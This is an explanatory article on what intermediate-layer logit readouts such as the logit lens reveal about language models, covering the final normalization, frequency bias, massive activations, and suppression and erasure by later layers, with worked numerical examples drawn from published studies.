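# What intermediate-layer logit readouts can and cannot show about what a language model knows

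## What an early readout computes and what it is taken to show

An early readout is a ranked list of words that a researcher computes from a language model's internal state before the model has finished processing its input. The best-known version, the logit lens (2020), applies the model's last step early. That step turns an internal state into a score for every word in the vocabulary. The tuned lens (2023) adds a trained correction at each depth, and the Jacobian lens (2026) adds an estimate of the average effect of the remaining processing. Researchers use these lists to find the depth at which an answer forms, or to look for reasoning steps that don't appear in the model's output. Many describe the list as what the model "believes" at that depth, but others object to the word, and the disagreement depends on what the calculation involves.

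### From text to scores

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) points out that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. A language model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. The largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, the model on which the logit lens was first used, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and vectors of 1,600 numbers.

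These vectors pass through a stack of layers, 48 of them in that version of GPT-2. Each layer has two parts. Attention lets the vector at one position take in information from the vectors at earlier positions, though never from later ones. A small network called a multilayer perceptron then works on each position separately. Both parts add their result to the vector instead of replacing it. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream: the vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. With h_ℓ for its value after layer ℓ, and u_ℓ for what layer ℓ adds, the stream after all L layers is

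h_L = h_0 + u_1 + u_2 + … + u_L

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the same sum in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks. They find it useful because a researcher can divide the model's computation into contributions from separate components.

After the last layer, the model rescales h_L with a final normalization and multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix, W_U. This matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Each row yields one number, the token's logit, which is higher the better the rescaled vector lines up with that row. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. Three tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0 get probabilities of about 67, 24 and 9 percent. A program picks a token from this distribution, appends it to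 the text and runs the model again. The model produces a distribution at every position of the input, but only the one at the last position is used to pick the next token.

### The logit lens

Every h_ℓ has the same length as h_L, so the model's last step will accept any of them. The real output and the logit lens differ in one index:

Real output: p_L = softmax(W_U · norm(h_L))

Logit lens: p_ℓ = softmax(W_U · norm(h_ℓ))

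One run of the model gives h_ℓ for every layer. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026), which applies the lens to fake-news detectors, notes that the two lines coincide at the top layer. At any lower layer, the lens leaves out everything the later layers add, u_(ℓ+1) to u_L. It keeps the normalization, which rescales each state by a different amount, though some published formulas drop it.

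The method first appeared in the blog post *interpreting GPT* (2020), in which nostalgebraist ran GPT-2 on a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper and printed the top-ranked token at each layer and position. The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense. Later layers gave shallow guesses, words of the right part of speech or register, and then better ones. The distribution often got close to the final one well before the last layer. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the lens gave "oreceptor" at one layer and the correct "oregressive" at a later one. After "model with 175", it gave "million" at some layers, but the model's final prediction was a comma, where the real text has "billion". By the middle layers, the model's final top token usually already ranked high.

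Another of the post's findings depended more on how it was measured. The author compared the distributions by KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and found that GPT-2's state after the first layer already looked more like the final output than like the input token. The model seemed to discard the input immediately. Two readers then suggested measuring from the input instead, since KL divergence gives different results in the two directions. The jump after the first layer was then far smaller. Input tokens also often kept ranks in the hundreds or thousands, which is fairly high among 50,000.

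The post's most instructive example is a prompt that repeats itself. The phrase "when people say plasma" occurs in a first sentence about a state of matter and again, after "Other times", in a second. GPT-2 predicts the second "plasma" correctly, but the word ranks far down the list until the very last layers. This surprised nostalgebraist because the repetition is obvious. Induction heads, which were described in later research, are a likely explanation. *Transformers*, a textbook chapter by Jurafsky and Martin (2025), describes them as attention components that search back for an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the score of whatever followed it. If such a head copies late in the network, then "plasma" is in the residual stream at its first occurrence all along but reaches the position of the second "say" only near the top. A readout covers only one position, so it can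 miss information at earlier positions that later layers can still use.

The trick might not work, as nostalgebraist explains. A network could compute exactly what GPT-2 computes, except that each layer also rotates its vectors in some arbitrary way and the next layer allows for the rotation. The outputs would be identical and the vectors would carry the same information, but W_U would turn the rotated vectors into gibberish. The post gives two reasons why this mostly doesn't happen in real models. First, each layer computes x + f(x), so a vector's coordinates stay the same by default, and the model would have to learn to rotate them. Second, training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, which favours many small changes over one large one. A single change of size 1 incurs a penalty of 1, while ten changes of size 0.1 incur a total penalty of 0.1. Both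 are reasons to expect the same coordinate system in every layer, but neither guarantees it. Belrose and colleagues' *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) includes a sample passage on which the lens gave nothing interpretable before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model of the same general design.

### The word "believes"

The post introduced the lens as a way to see what GPT "believes" (the quotation marks are in the original) after each step of processing. The author expected the activations to hold other information that no list of token scores would reveal, and wrote that the lens shows "some of what is going on, not all of it".

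Later writers have tended to drop the quotation marks. In *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook for graduate students, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues describe the readout at a given step as the "current belief of the model", perhaps noisy in early layers, and the sequence of readouts as an "evolution of belief". Lincroft and colleagues (2026), writing for beginners, say instead that the lens shows information present in a state, but not what the model will say or what it uses internally. Later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and information the model relies on may never rank high.

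Sometimes the same work includes both readings. Barez and colleagues define the lens as revealing what the model would predict if computation stopped at a given layer, then warn that its tokens represent at most information that someone could recover from the state. These are different claims, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the other.

### Four claims

A workshop that Lincroft and colleagues held for philosophy students supplies a good test case. One student, who was looking for gender stereotypes, gave Llama-3.1-8B the prompt "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". Several intermediate layers ranked "steward" highly before the final layer settled on "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The student might conclude any of the following:

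1. Truncation: a network cut off at one of those layers, with the final step attached there, would give "steward" a high score.
2. Recovery: the state at that layer contains information about "steward" that an observer can extract.
3. Use: the later layers act on that information when they produce the output.
4. Belief: the model, at that depth, believes that a steward is to a pilot as an actress is to an actor.

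The truncation claim is true by definition, because the formula for p_ℓ describes removing the layers above ℓ and feeding h_ℓ to the normalization and the unembedding. But ordinary training does not train this truncated network. It adjusts the weights so that p_L predicts the next token. The training loss does not include p_ℓ, and h_ℓ affects the loss only through the later layers.

Suppose that layer 20 adds some vector v to the stream, the next few layers use it, and layer 30 adds −v. The final output contains no direct trace of v, but the readouts from layers 20 to 29 will show whatever tokens v happens to line up with, sensible or not. Nothing in training discourages this. Jurafsky and Martin say that the user of the lens is "pretending" that an intermediate vector is the final one, although training never prepared the network's inner layers for that role. The list of tokens comes from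 a different, shorter network, with an output stage that never had to work at that depth. Calling it "what the model would say if it had to answer now" is misleading because it suggests that the list is the model's provisional answer.

Recovery is a more useful claim but a less certain one. If the lens produces the right token on many prompts, and that token changes as the prompt changes, then the information must be in the state, because the lens has no trained parts of its own that could have supplied it. A single list of tokens is much weaker evidence, because softmax turns any vector, even a random one, into probabilities that add up to one, so some token is always at the top.

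The fake-news paper has this problem. Its models answer A or B, but in the middle layers the top token is often an ordinary word. One of the paper's two confidence measures therefore keeps only A and B and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. A state that gave A 0.03 percent and B 0.01 percent would then count as 75 percent confident in A. The two measures agree closely on the paper's large effects, and the authors base no claim on the small effect where they differ. They also look for the informative signal in the upper layers, where answer letters appear.

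The unembedding matrix can also make a readout misleading. Researchers have found English words in the intermediate layers of models whose input and output are both in other languages, and some conclude that the models pass through English internally. Course notes from Northeastern University raise the possibility that the unembedding, trained mostly on English, may project almost any vector onto English tokens. Failing to find a word doesn't show that the information is missing either, because the rotated network in nostalgebraist's argument loses no information and would still give an unreadable list.

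A paper can limit its claim to what a readout recovers. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, treats its lens results as a sign of what is decodable and does not call them direct causal evidence. It restricts the lens analysis to the last ten layers, where romanized word pieces are legible.

To support the use claim, a researcher has to change the state and see whether the output changes. Lincroft and colleagues did this with two unfinished sentences, one about the Eiffel Tower and one about the Colosseum, each of which stops just before the name of the landmark's city. At layer 20, the lens on "Tower" ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. When they copied that state into the Colosseum prompt, at the last token of "Colosseum", the model's answer changed from "Rome" to "Paris". So the later layers do use something in the state. But they copied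 the whole vector, so the test doesn't show that those layers use the part that lines up with the word "Paris", let alone the part that lines up with "France", which the lens ranked first. Nobody ran such a test on "steward".

Belief requires still more. At a minimum, the content would have to influence what the model goes on to do, and there would have to be some standard for what counts as believing, which a ranked list doesn't provide. Methods described in terms of belief often don't require belief in this sense. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) offers what it calls "white-box belief reading" as an aid to reinforcement learning. The training method splits a model's worked solution at some point, lets the model finish it in more than one way and compares the results. Each split takes a lot of compute. To choose the point, the researchers append a phrase that prompts for the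 final answer at successive line breaks, feed in the answer that the solution eventually reached, and record the log-probability that the lens assigns to that answer at every layer. They split the solution just before the step where this profile changes most.

For that purpose, the profile only has to shift at the steps where the chance of a correct answer shifts, which the paper tests by completing solutions many times from each point. For every combination of model and benchmark, one or another of its three signals, which include the lens, outperformed the alternatives. A poor signal would only waste a split, since the credit for each step comes from checking the finished answers. The method also supplies the answer, so the lens measures support for a known candidate. The method could work just as well if the profile merely correlated with progress through the problem.

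## How the final LayerNorm changes an early readout

The logit lens applies the model's final normalization at every layer. This normalization discards the length of the state, gives some coordinates more weight than others and, in many models, adds a fixed vector. Training fitted the weights and any added vector to the states that leave the last layer. Some features of an early readout therefore come from the normalization and would look much the same whatever the state contained.

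### The calculation

GPT-2 uses LayerNorm. For a state h, LayerNorm subtracts the mean of its coordinates, divides by their standard deviation σ, multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain γ and adds a learned bias β:

LN(h) = γ ⊙ (h − mean(h)) / σ + β

σ = √(average of (h_i − mean(h))² + ε)

The symbol ⊙ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Llama and many other recent models use RMSNorm, which has no mean subtraction and no bias. Its σ is the root mean square of the coordinates. Multiplying the LayerNorm output by the unembedding gives the logits:

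logits = (1/σ) · W_U diag(γ) (h − mean(h)) + W_U β

Here diag(γ) is the matrix with the gains on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The part containing h is the content term. The other part, W_U β, is a constant term, which is the same for every input, position and layer. RMSNorm models have no constant term.

Since σ is a single positive number, dividing by it can't reorder the tokens within the content term. A larger σ only brings their scores closer together, which flattens the softmax distribution. In an RMSNorm model, σ therefore affects the readout's confidence but not its ranking. With LayerNorm, σ can also change the ranking, but only by changing the size of the content term relative to the constant term. Suppose the content scores before division are 6 for a rare word and 4 for "the", and the constant term adds 1 to "the". The rare word leads 6 to 5 when σ = 1, but "the" leads 2 to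 1.5 when σ = 4.

The gain affects how tokens rank because a coordinate with a gain of 3 counts three times as much as one with a gain of 1. Tokens whose rows of W_U have large entries at that coordinate move up or down as a result. The lens multiplies the coordinate by 3 even if an early layer uses it for some other purpose.

### Two states with the same readout

Take an RMSNorm model with two tokens, A and B, states of two numbers, gains of 1 and an identity matrix for the unembedding, so that the normalized coordinates are the logits. The states (0.3, 0.1) and (6, 2) have root mean squares of 0.22 and 4.47. Dividing each state by its own value gives (1.34, 0.45) both times, and softmax turns that gap of 0.89 into 71 percent for A. Now let a later layer add (−1, 3) to each:

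| State | Readout | State after the update | Readout after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.1) | 71% A | (−0.7, 3.1) | 84% B |
| (6, 2) | 71% A | (5, 5) | 50% each |

The same update reverses the prediction from (0.3, 0.1) but only brings the prediction from (6, 2) to a tie. Adding the same update to both states is realistic because attention and the multilayer perceptron also normalize the stream before using it. At a single position, the next layer's perceptron receives the same input from both states, up to ε, so it produces the same output. But it adds that output to the unnormalized stream, where the length of the state matters.

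The lens discards the length of the state, so a readout of 71 percent doesn't show how easily later layers could overturn it. A researcher can find out by comparing that length with the lengths of the later updates.

### Neurons that set confidence through σ

Models use the final LayerNorm's division. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied a group of neurons in the last layer's multilayer perceptron. These neurons looked paradoxical because their output weights are large, which weight decay penalizes, yet the vectors they add to the residual stream hardly line up with any token. The researchers call them entropy neurons, after entropy, the usual measure of how spread out a distribution is.

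This happens because vectors in some directions add almost nothing to any token's score when multiplied by W_U. GPT-2 Small, whose states have 768 coordinates, has about a dozen such directions. A vector in one of them still makes the state longer, which raises σ and shrinks all the scores together. If the states in the two-token example have a third coordinate that adds nothing to either token's score directly, A gets about 75 percent for the state (6, 2, 0) and 64 percent for (6, 2, 10), with the order of the tokens unchanged.

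To test this, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average value and measured the change in the model's loss, once with σ free to change and once with σ held at its original value. The two results hardly differed for 100 randomly chosen neurons. They differed a lot for six entropy neurons, some of which had little effect once σ was fixed. The normalization accounted for about 80 percent of the effect in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30 to 40 percent in Pythia and Gemma.

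Repeated text provides the clearest example. The researchers gave GPT-2 Small 100-token passages, each repeated once. On the second pass the model can copy, and its predictions become confident, but one entropy neuron also becomes more active and reduces that confidence. When the researchers capped the neuron's activation at its first-pass average, the entropy of the output fell by up to 70 percent. The neuron's activity increases the loss slightly when the copied token is right and reduces it by a larger amount when the token is wrong.

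Any readout taken before the last layer leaves out the effect of these neurons. If a token has 90 percent probability in the readout just before the last layer and 60 percent in the output, the last layer may only have made the state vector longer, without adding anything against that token or in favour of another. Changes in confidence from layer to layer are therefore hard to interpret near the top of a network, even where the ranking of tokens is stable.

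### Why contributions do not add up exactly

The residual stream is a sum, so it is natural to divide the logits among the layers in the same way. The share of an update u_k would be

(1/σ) · W_U diag(γ) (u_k − mean(u_k))

with σ taken from the complete state. Such shares, together with that of the initial vector h_0, do add up to the content term. Researchers call the method direct logit attribution, and they call holding σ at its recorded value "freezing" the LayerNorm. Freezing assumes that σ would have been the same without the update in question. But σ depends on every update at once, so removing one also rescales the shares of all the others.

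The two-token example shows how large the error can be. In the state (0.3, 0.1), A's logit is 0.9 higher than B's. After the update, B's is 1.7 higher than A's, a total change of 2.6. With σ frozen at its final value of 2.25, the method calculates the update's contribution as only 1.8. It misses the other 0.8, which comes from the increase in σ shrinking A's original lead from 0.9 to 0.1. The error is much smaller for (6, 2) because the update barely changes σ.

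The same problem affects comparisons between layers. Subtracting the readout at layer 20 from the readout at layer 21 doesn't isolate what layer 21 added, because each readout has its own σ. Deleting a component can also lower σ, which increases the other components' contributions to the logits and can hide the effect of the deletion. This is one way a network appears to repair itself.

In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025), Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues measured the error in GPT-2 Small. For each attention head, they compared the frozen estimate with the actual change in the correct token's logit when they subtracted the head's output from the final state. Over 1,000 sequences, the average discrepancy was 49 percent of the average effect, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 30 to 66 percent.

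They then removed the normalization to avoid this difficulty. Mean subtraction, gain and bias are linear or constant operations that can be merged into neighbouring weights, but division by σ cannot. The researchers therefore replaced σ with a fixed average, one normalization at a time, and trained the model briefly after each replacement to let it adapt. This took 300 training steps for GPT-2 Small and 800 for GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. Removing every normalization at once damaged the model irreparably.

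The converted models predict text nearly as well as the originals. On a filtered test set, their loss was 0.03 to 0.1 higher than that of the best comparison model. But on unfiltered text, the converted GPT-2 XL put so much probability on wrong tokens in a very small number of sequences that its average loss reached 130, although its median loss stayed close to the original's.

Direct logit attribution has zero error in these models, because a fixed σ makes the last step linear apart from a constant. The same algebra applies to the logit lens, though Baroni and colleagues didn't test it. The difference in logits between two layers' readouts is now exactly what the layers between them contributed through the last step. The readout also now depends on the length of the state. With σ fixed at 1, the state (0.3, 0.1) gives A 55 percent and (6, 2) gives it 98 percent.

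Removing LayerNorm does not make it easier to predict what the later layers would do with an intermediate state. Baroni and colleagues tested attribution patching, which uses a gradient to estimate how the output would change if one internal state were swapped for another. Many had blamed LayerNorm for the method's errors, but the estimates were no better in the GPT-2 Small converted to run without it. The network's other nonlinear parts are the more likely cause, and simplifying the last step does not help a readout that skips those parts predict their effect.

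The conversion also supports the account of entropy neurons. Replacing the activations of the three strongest in GPT-2 Medium with averages changes the original model's loss but not the converted model's, where no σ responds to them. The converted model is overconfident, with an average output entropy of 2.53 compared with 2.86 for the original, and the researchers suspect that losing these neurons' effect is only part of the reason. They recommend caution in using converted models as stand-ins for the originals, because the internals are similar but not identical. They converted only GPT-2 models.

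### The constant term favours frequent words

A model with no information about the context does best by assigning each token a probability equal to its overall frequency. Softmax produces those probabilities when the logits equal the log frequencies. *A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models* (2022) recommends initializing the output layer's bias to the log frequencies. GPT-2 has no output-layer bias, so W_U β is the only fixed term in its last step.

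In *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) found that the final LayerNorm's bias, β, had learned to encode word frequency. In GPT-2 Small, the rank correlation between a token's entry in W_U β and its frequency in the training text was 0.78. Deleting β raised the KL divergence between the model's average prediction over a test set and the corpus frequencies from 0.14 to 0.83. When they trained the model further on abstracts of machine-learning papers, W_U β shifted towards the word frequencies of the abstracts.

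The effect depends heavily on model size. Deleting β raised the divergence to 0.34 in GPT-2 Medium but only to 0.17 in the two largest versions. It also raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, from 19.4 to 65.9 in GPT-2 Small but only from 11.4 to 12.1 in GPT-2 XL.

The constant term favors common words at every layer, including layers where the state holds little about the next token. This can make the logit lens look more successful than it is, because a common test measures how highly an early readout ranks the model's final top token, which is often a common word. A self-described beginner ran this test on GPT-2 Small in a forum post that mainly compares the logit lens with the Jacobian lens. The constant term had a correlation of about 0.66 with log token frequency. At layer 0, the logit lens gave the model's final top token a median rank of 43 over 60 prompts.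 Subtracting the constant term worsened the median rank to 910.

That evidence comes from one post about one small model, and the results of Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that the drop would be smaller in GPT-2 XL. Rank 910 is still within the top 2 percent of the vocabulary, though the state may carry some frequency information that the subtraction doesn't remove. Researchers can easily control for the risk by subtracting W_U β or by comparing one token's logit across prompts, which cancels the constant. The tuned lens needs a similar check because it learns a bias for each layer.

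RMSNorm models have no β, but they can favour frequent words in another way. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) studied eight models and found that each has between 4 and 38 last-layer coordinates, out of several thousand, that take extreme values on most inputs. In five of the models, including versions of Llama, Mistral, Qwen and OLMo 2, these outlier dimensions push predictions towards common words regardless of context.

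Setting the 38 outlier dimensions of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to zero cut its accuracy at predicting the next token from 49.9 to 32.2 percent, while zeroing the same number of random dimensions changed accuracy by no more than 0.1 points in any model. With only its outlier dimensions kept, Pythia 12B predicted 195 different tokens over 50,000 contexts, down from 7,504, and predicted "the" in 15,272 of those contexts. Even where the intact model correctly predicts "States", the outliers still favour "the", and the other dimensions outweigh them. For this reason, Macocco and colleagues compare the outliers to a constant term.

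How much of the boost to common words reaches an early readout depends on where the model produces the outliers. Most of them aren't outliers in earlier layers. In the Llama model, the boost appears to come from the last layer's multilayer perceptron, which an early readout leaves out. In Pythia 12B, which uses LayerNorm, the final gain and bias also contribute, and the lens applies both at every depth. If common words rise in one model's late readouts, its late layers may therefore be adding a frequency correction that another model's readouts include from the first layer.

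### Massive activations

Another kind of extreme value distorts σ itself. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that a few activations in a model can be up to 100,000 times larger than the others. In LLaMA2-7B, they occur in two fixed coordinates, at the first token of the text and at the first full stop or line break. Their values hardly depend on the input, and they act as fixed biases in attention.

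Consider a state of 4,096 numbers, all of size 1 except for a single value of 1,000. The large value raises the root mean square from 1 to about 16. Dividing by that shrinks the other values to about 0.06 and leaves the large one at about 64. Unless the gain on that coordinate is small, the readout mostly ranks tokens by their entries in one column of W_U. The ranking will then be nearly the same for every text, even though the other 4,095 numbers vary.

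This has little effect on the model's real output. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that massive activations appear in shallow layers, persist through the middle layers and diminish in the final ones. An early readout therefore divides by a σ that includes a huge component that the network mostly removes before it applies the final LayerNorm. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), massive activations emerge at one particular layer, where unusually large weights amplify the affected token, and then pass directly to the layers above. A readout at that position could change completely from one layer to the next without any change in what the model is about to predict.

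Most studies read the last position of a prompt, where massive activations are less likely. However, *From Attention to Activation* (2024) shows that GPT-2 Medium has outliers in the same few coordinates at every position, though the most extreme are at the first. The size of the largest activations also differs greatly between models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) measured maximum values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but in Llama-3-8B and one of the OLMo models the values grew gradually and reached only 30 to 40 in the final layers. It is worth checking σ at a position before interpreting a strange list of tokens there.

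The normalization seems to be part of why models can tolerate such values. In GPT-2 Medium, the length of the first token's state jumps from about 500 to 3,600 early in the network. In the version Baroni and colleagues converted, it stays between about 300 and 500 throughout. Their training included a penalty on uneven lengths, but they saw the same change without it.

### Which parts papers apply

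Papers that report logit-lens results differ in whether and how they normalize the hidden state. According to a note in *interpreting GPT*, its activations are taken after the layer norm but before the learned pointwise transformation, so they include the division by σ but not the gain. *LLM Microscope* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2025), which uses lens readouts to predict whether a model's answer is correct, writes the logits as W_U h_ℓ, with no normalization. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of why models miscount the letters in a word, normalizes each state with what it calls the corresponding LayerNorm or RMSNorm. That could mean the final norm or the one belonging to the nearest part of the layer, and each has its own learned gain.

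A formula that leaves out the gain γ may still apply it, if the gains have already been multiplied into W_U. Stolfo and colleagues did this before their analysis, and it is a common step that doesn't change the model's output.

The effect of omitting part of the final norm depends on what a study measures. Liu and colleagues worked with Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, all of which use RMSNorm. Their classifier's features include token rank and entropy. If their code follows their formula, which leaves out the division by σ, the ranks are unaffected but entropy partly measures the length of the state. The classifier can still learn from entropy, and the length may even help it. Omitting the gain would change both the ranks and the entropy.

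*Backward Lens* (2024), which applies the lens to gradients instead of states, found that vectors of almost zero length decode to much the same tokens as the zero vector. The LayerNorm formula gives the same result, because for a short enough vector ε dominates σ, the content term vanishes and only W_U β remains. To avoid this, the paper suggests rescaling each vector before applying the lens.

Comparing a program's top-layer readout with the model's output is a simple way to check which version of the final normalization the program computes. The two must match exactly if the program applies the complete normalization, and will generally differ if it leaves out the gain, the bias or the division.

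## What the later layers add, remove and repair

A logit-lens readout that applies the complete final normalization still omits the later updates, u_(ℓ+1) to u_L. The final state is

h_L = h_ℓ + u_(ℓ+1) + u_(ℓ+2) + … + u_L

and the lens keeps only h_ℓ. Written this way, the omitted part looks like a separate correction, as if the state at layer ℓ held one share of the answer and the later layers supplied the rest from somewhere else. But each layer calculates its update from the state below it. With F_k for the calculation that layer k performs,

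u_(ℓ+1) = F_(ℓ+1)(h_ℓ)

u_(ℓ+2) = F_(ℓ+2)(h_ℓ + u_(ℓ+1))

and so on up to layer L. Attention also takes in states from earlier positions. Once those are fixed, h_ℓ determines every later update, so a change to h_ℓ generally changes the omitted part too.

### Paris and Rome

Suppose that an early state gives Paris a score of 5 and Rome a score of 3, and that a later layer subtracts 60% of the Paris score it receives. Ignoring normalization, the layer subtracts 3, so the final scores are 2 for Paris and 3 for Rome. A readout of the early state ranks Paris first, but the model answers "Rome".

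If we delete the part of the early state that raises the score for Paris, that score drops from 5 to 0 in the readout but only from 2 to 0 in the output, because the later layer has nothing left to subtract. A researcher who treated the later layer's subtraction of 3 as a fixed correction would have expected a final score of −3.

The readout and the model also have different thresholds. With Rome at 3, the readout puts Paris first if its early score is above 3, but the model does so only if that score is above 7.5, because only 40 percent of it survives. Between 3 and 7.5, the two give different answers. Comparing Paris's early score across prompts would still be informative, even where the readout's top token is wrong, because a higher early score always means a higher final score.

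### The lens as a truncated series

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets*, give the omission a mathematical form. A jet is a Taylor series that stops after a chosen number of terms. It approximates a function near some base point, using the function's value and derivatives at that point. Here the function is the model's last step, Dec(h) = W_U · norm(h), and the base point is h_ℓ:

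Dec(h_L) = Dec(h_ℓ) + δ

A zeroth-order jet keeps only the value at the base point, Dec(h_ℓ), which is the logit lens. The remainder δ is the lens's error. In the example, δ is −3 for Paris and 0 for Rome.

A first-order jet adds a linear term, in which D is the matrix of the last step's derivatives at h_ℓ:

Dec(h_ℓ) + D · (h_L − h_ℓ)

Chen and colleagues find that higher-order versions give more meaningful tokens than the plain lens on GPT-Neo-2.7B, where the plain lens often produces nonsense. The first-order jet's logits also match the model's output more closely. But its linear term contains h_L − h_ℓ, the sum of all the later updates, so the first-order jet does not read h_ℓ alone. If the last step were linear apart from a constant, as in the models Baroni and colleagues converted to run without LayerNorm, the first-order jet would return the model's exact output at every layer. A closer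 match is therefore not evidence that the early state already contained the answer.

Adding terms does not always shrink the remainder. Chen and colleagues explain that it need not vanish at higher orders, because the user chooses the base points, and they offer the method as a way to rewrite a computation, not as an approximation. They report that the remainder is often small in practice, with a cosine similarity close to 1 between the expanded logits and the real ones. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Two sets of logits can have a high cosine similarity and still favour different answers. For example, if the scores for Paris and Rome are (5, 3) in one set and (2, 3) in the other, the cosine similarity is 0.90, but the first set favours Paris and the second favours Rome.

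### Direct and indirect effects

Another way to describe the omission is to follow one small vector v that some component adds to the stream at layer ℓ. The residual connections carry v unchanged to the top, where it affects the logits directly. Later layers also read v, and their updates change as a result. Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, separate these direct and indirect effects with the Jacobian of each layer, the matrix of derivatives that gives the change in the layer's update for a small change in its input. With two layers still to come, the final state changes by about

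(I + J_2)(I + J_1)v = v + J_1 v + J_2 v + J_2 J_1 v

The identity matrix I represents the residual connection. The first term, v, is the direct effect. The next two are the effects through one later layer each, and the last is the effect through both. Applying the lens to v keeps only the first term. In the Paris example, the Jacobian for the Paris score is −0.6, so the total effect is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 times the direct effect.

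Lee and colleagues treat attention and the multilayer perceptron as separate modules, which doubles the number of factors. Ten layers below the top, the expansion has 2^20 terms, or just over a million, and the lens keeps only one of them. Many of the others may be tiny, so the count alone doesn't show how much the lens misses. Software can apply the whole product to v in a single pass, without listing the terms.

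### Suppression

An attention head in the second-to-last of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers acts much like the layer that lowers the score of "Paris". McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied this head in *Copy Suppression*. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict a second "love". The head attends to the "love" already in the text and lowers that token's score, which makes "war" more likely.

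The head's weights show how general this behaviour is. For 84.7 percent of the vocabulary, a token that the head attends to is among the ten whose scores it lowers most. The researchers also tested what attracts the head's attention by giving it an idealized input containing only one token's unembedding vector. For 95.7 percent of tokens, the head attended most strongly to the matching token.

McDougall and colleagues then removed everything else the head does. The reduced version could only lower the score of a token it attended to, and only if the logit lens ranked that token in the top 5 percent of tokens in the context at that position. This version preserved 76.9 percent of the head's direct effect on the output, measured by KL divergence, so copy suppression is most of what the head does on ordinary text. The researchers found similar heads in GPT-2 Medium and weaker cases in Pythia,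 another family of open models.

This result supports the lens in one respect, because using it to identify the tokens that the head responds to reproduced most of the head's effect. The readout at that depth tracks something that the model uses, but the model uses it to make the token less likely. If a word is already in the text and ranks high in a readout just below this head, the head will probably lower its score. The use claim can be true of "love" even though the effect on "love" is negative. The head can also lower the score of a correct token, and earlier studies of narrow tasks had noticed such heads because the heads consistently favoured the wrong answer.

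Single neurons also suppress tokens. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, multiplied each neuron's output weights by the unembedding to find the tokens whose scores it raises or lowers. Some neurons raise the scores of a coherent group of tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050, while others lower the scores of a group, such as tokens that contain an open parenthesis. In five versions of GPT-2 Medium trained from different random seeds, neurons that raise a group become more common from about halfway through the network, but in the final layers neurons that lower a group suddenly far outnumber them. Five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters showed largely the same pattern.

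Gurnee and colleagues found that neurons that suppress a group of tokens, such as years, are active far more often when the next token belongs to that group. Activity in these neurons therefore isn't a sign that the next token will be something else. Their explanation is that the neurons respond when a year is plausible but not certain, and that many neurons, some raising the score and others lowering it, produce a better-calibrated estimate than one would alone. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar tendency in whole layers, with late multilayer perceptrons lowering the score of the most likely token.

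A readout taken a few layers before the end therefore includes much of what raises the leading candidates but little of what lowers them. In models like these, it tends to overstate the model's confidence in its top candidate. Entropy neurons then lower that confidence further, which adds to the overstatement.

### Erasure

Later layers can also remove content regardless of its effect on the output. Many more neurons and attention outputs write to the residual stream than it has coordinates, and researchers had conjectured that some components free up space by deleting what earlier ones wrote. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a case of this in a four-layer model whose states have 512 coordinates.

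They measured how much of each component's output is still present in the residual stream at later points, with 1 meaning all of it and 0 meaning none. For one attention head in the first layer, the value rose to about 1 once the head had written its output, stayed there through the second layer, and fell to 0.12 after the third layer's attention heads. Six of those eight heads wrote in the opposite direction, together removing a median of 90.7 percent of the first-layer head's output.

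To check that the six heads were responding to the first one, the researchers kept its output out of the values those heads read and copy. The amount of the first head's output remaining after the third layer's attention then rose from 0.12 to 0.91. As with the Paris score, how much the later heads subtract depends on what they read.

A readout between the first head and the six others would include this content in full. Direct logit attribution has the same problem. For "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the method credits the first head with favouring "bottom" over "top". When Janiak and colleagues replaced the head's input with unrelated text, the head still seemed to favour "bottom" by about the same amount. Its output happens to line up with "bottom" for reasons unrelated to the cupboard, and the later heads cancel most of that effect. The researchers built three more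 such prompts, for "State", "Church" and a double underscore in Python code. The same replacement sharply changed the credit given to four other heads, as it should if those heads depend on the prompt.

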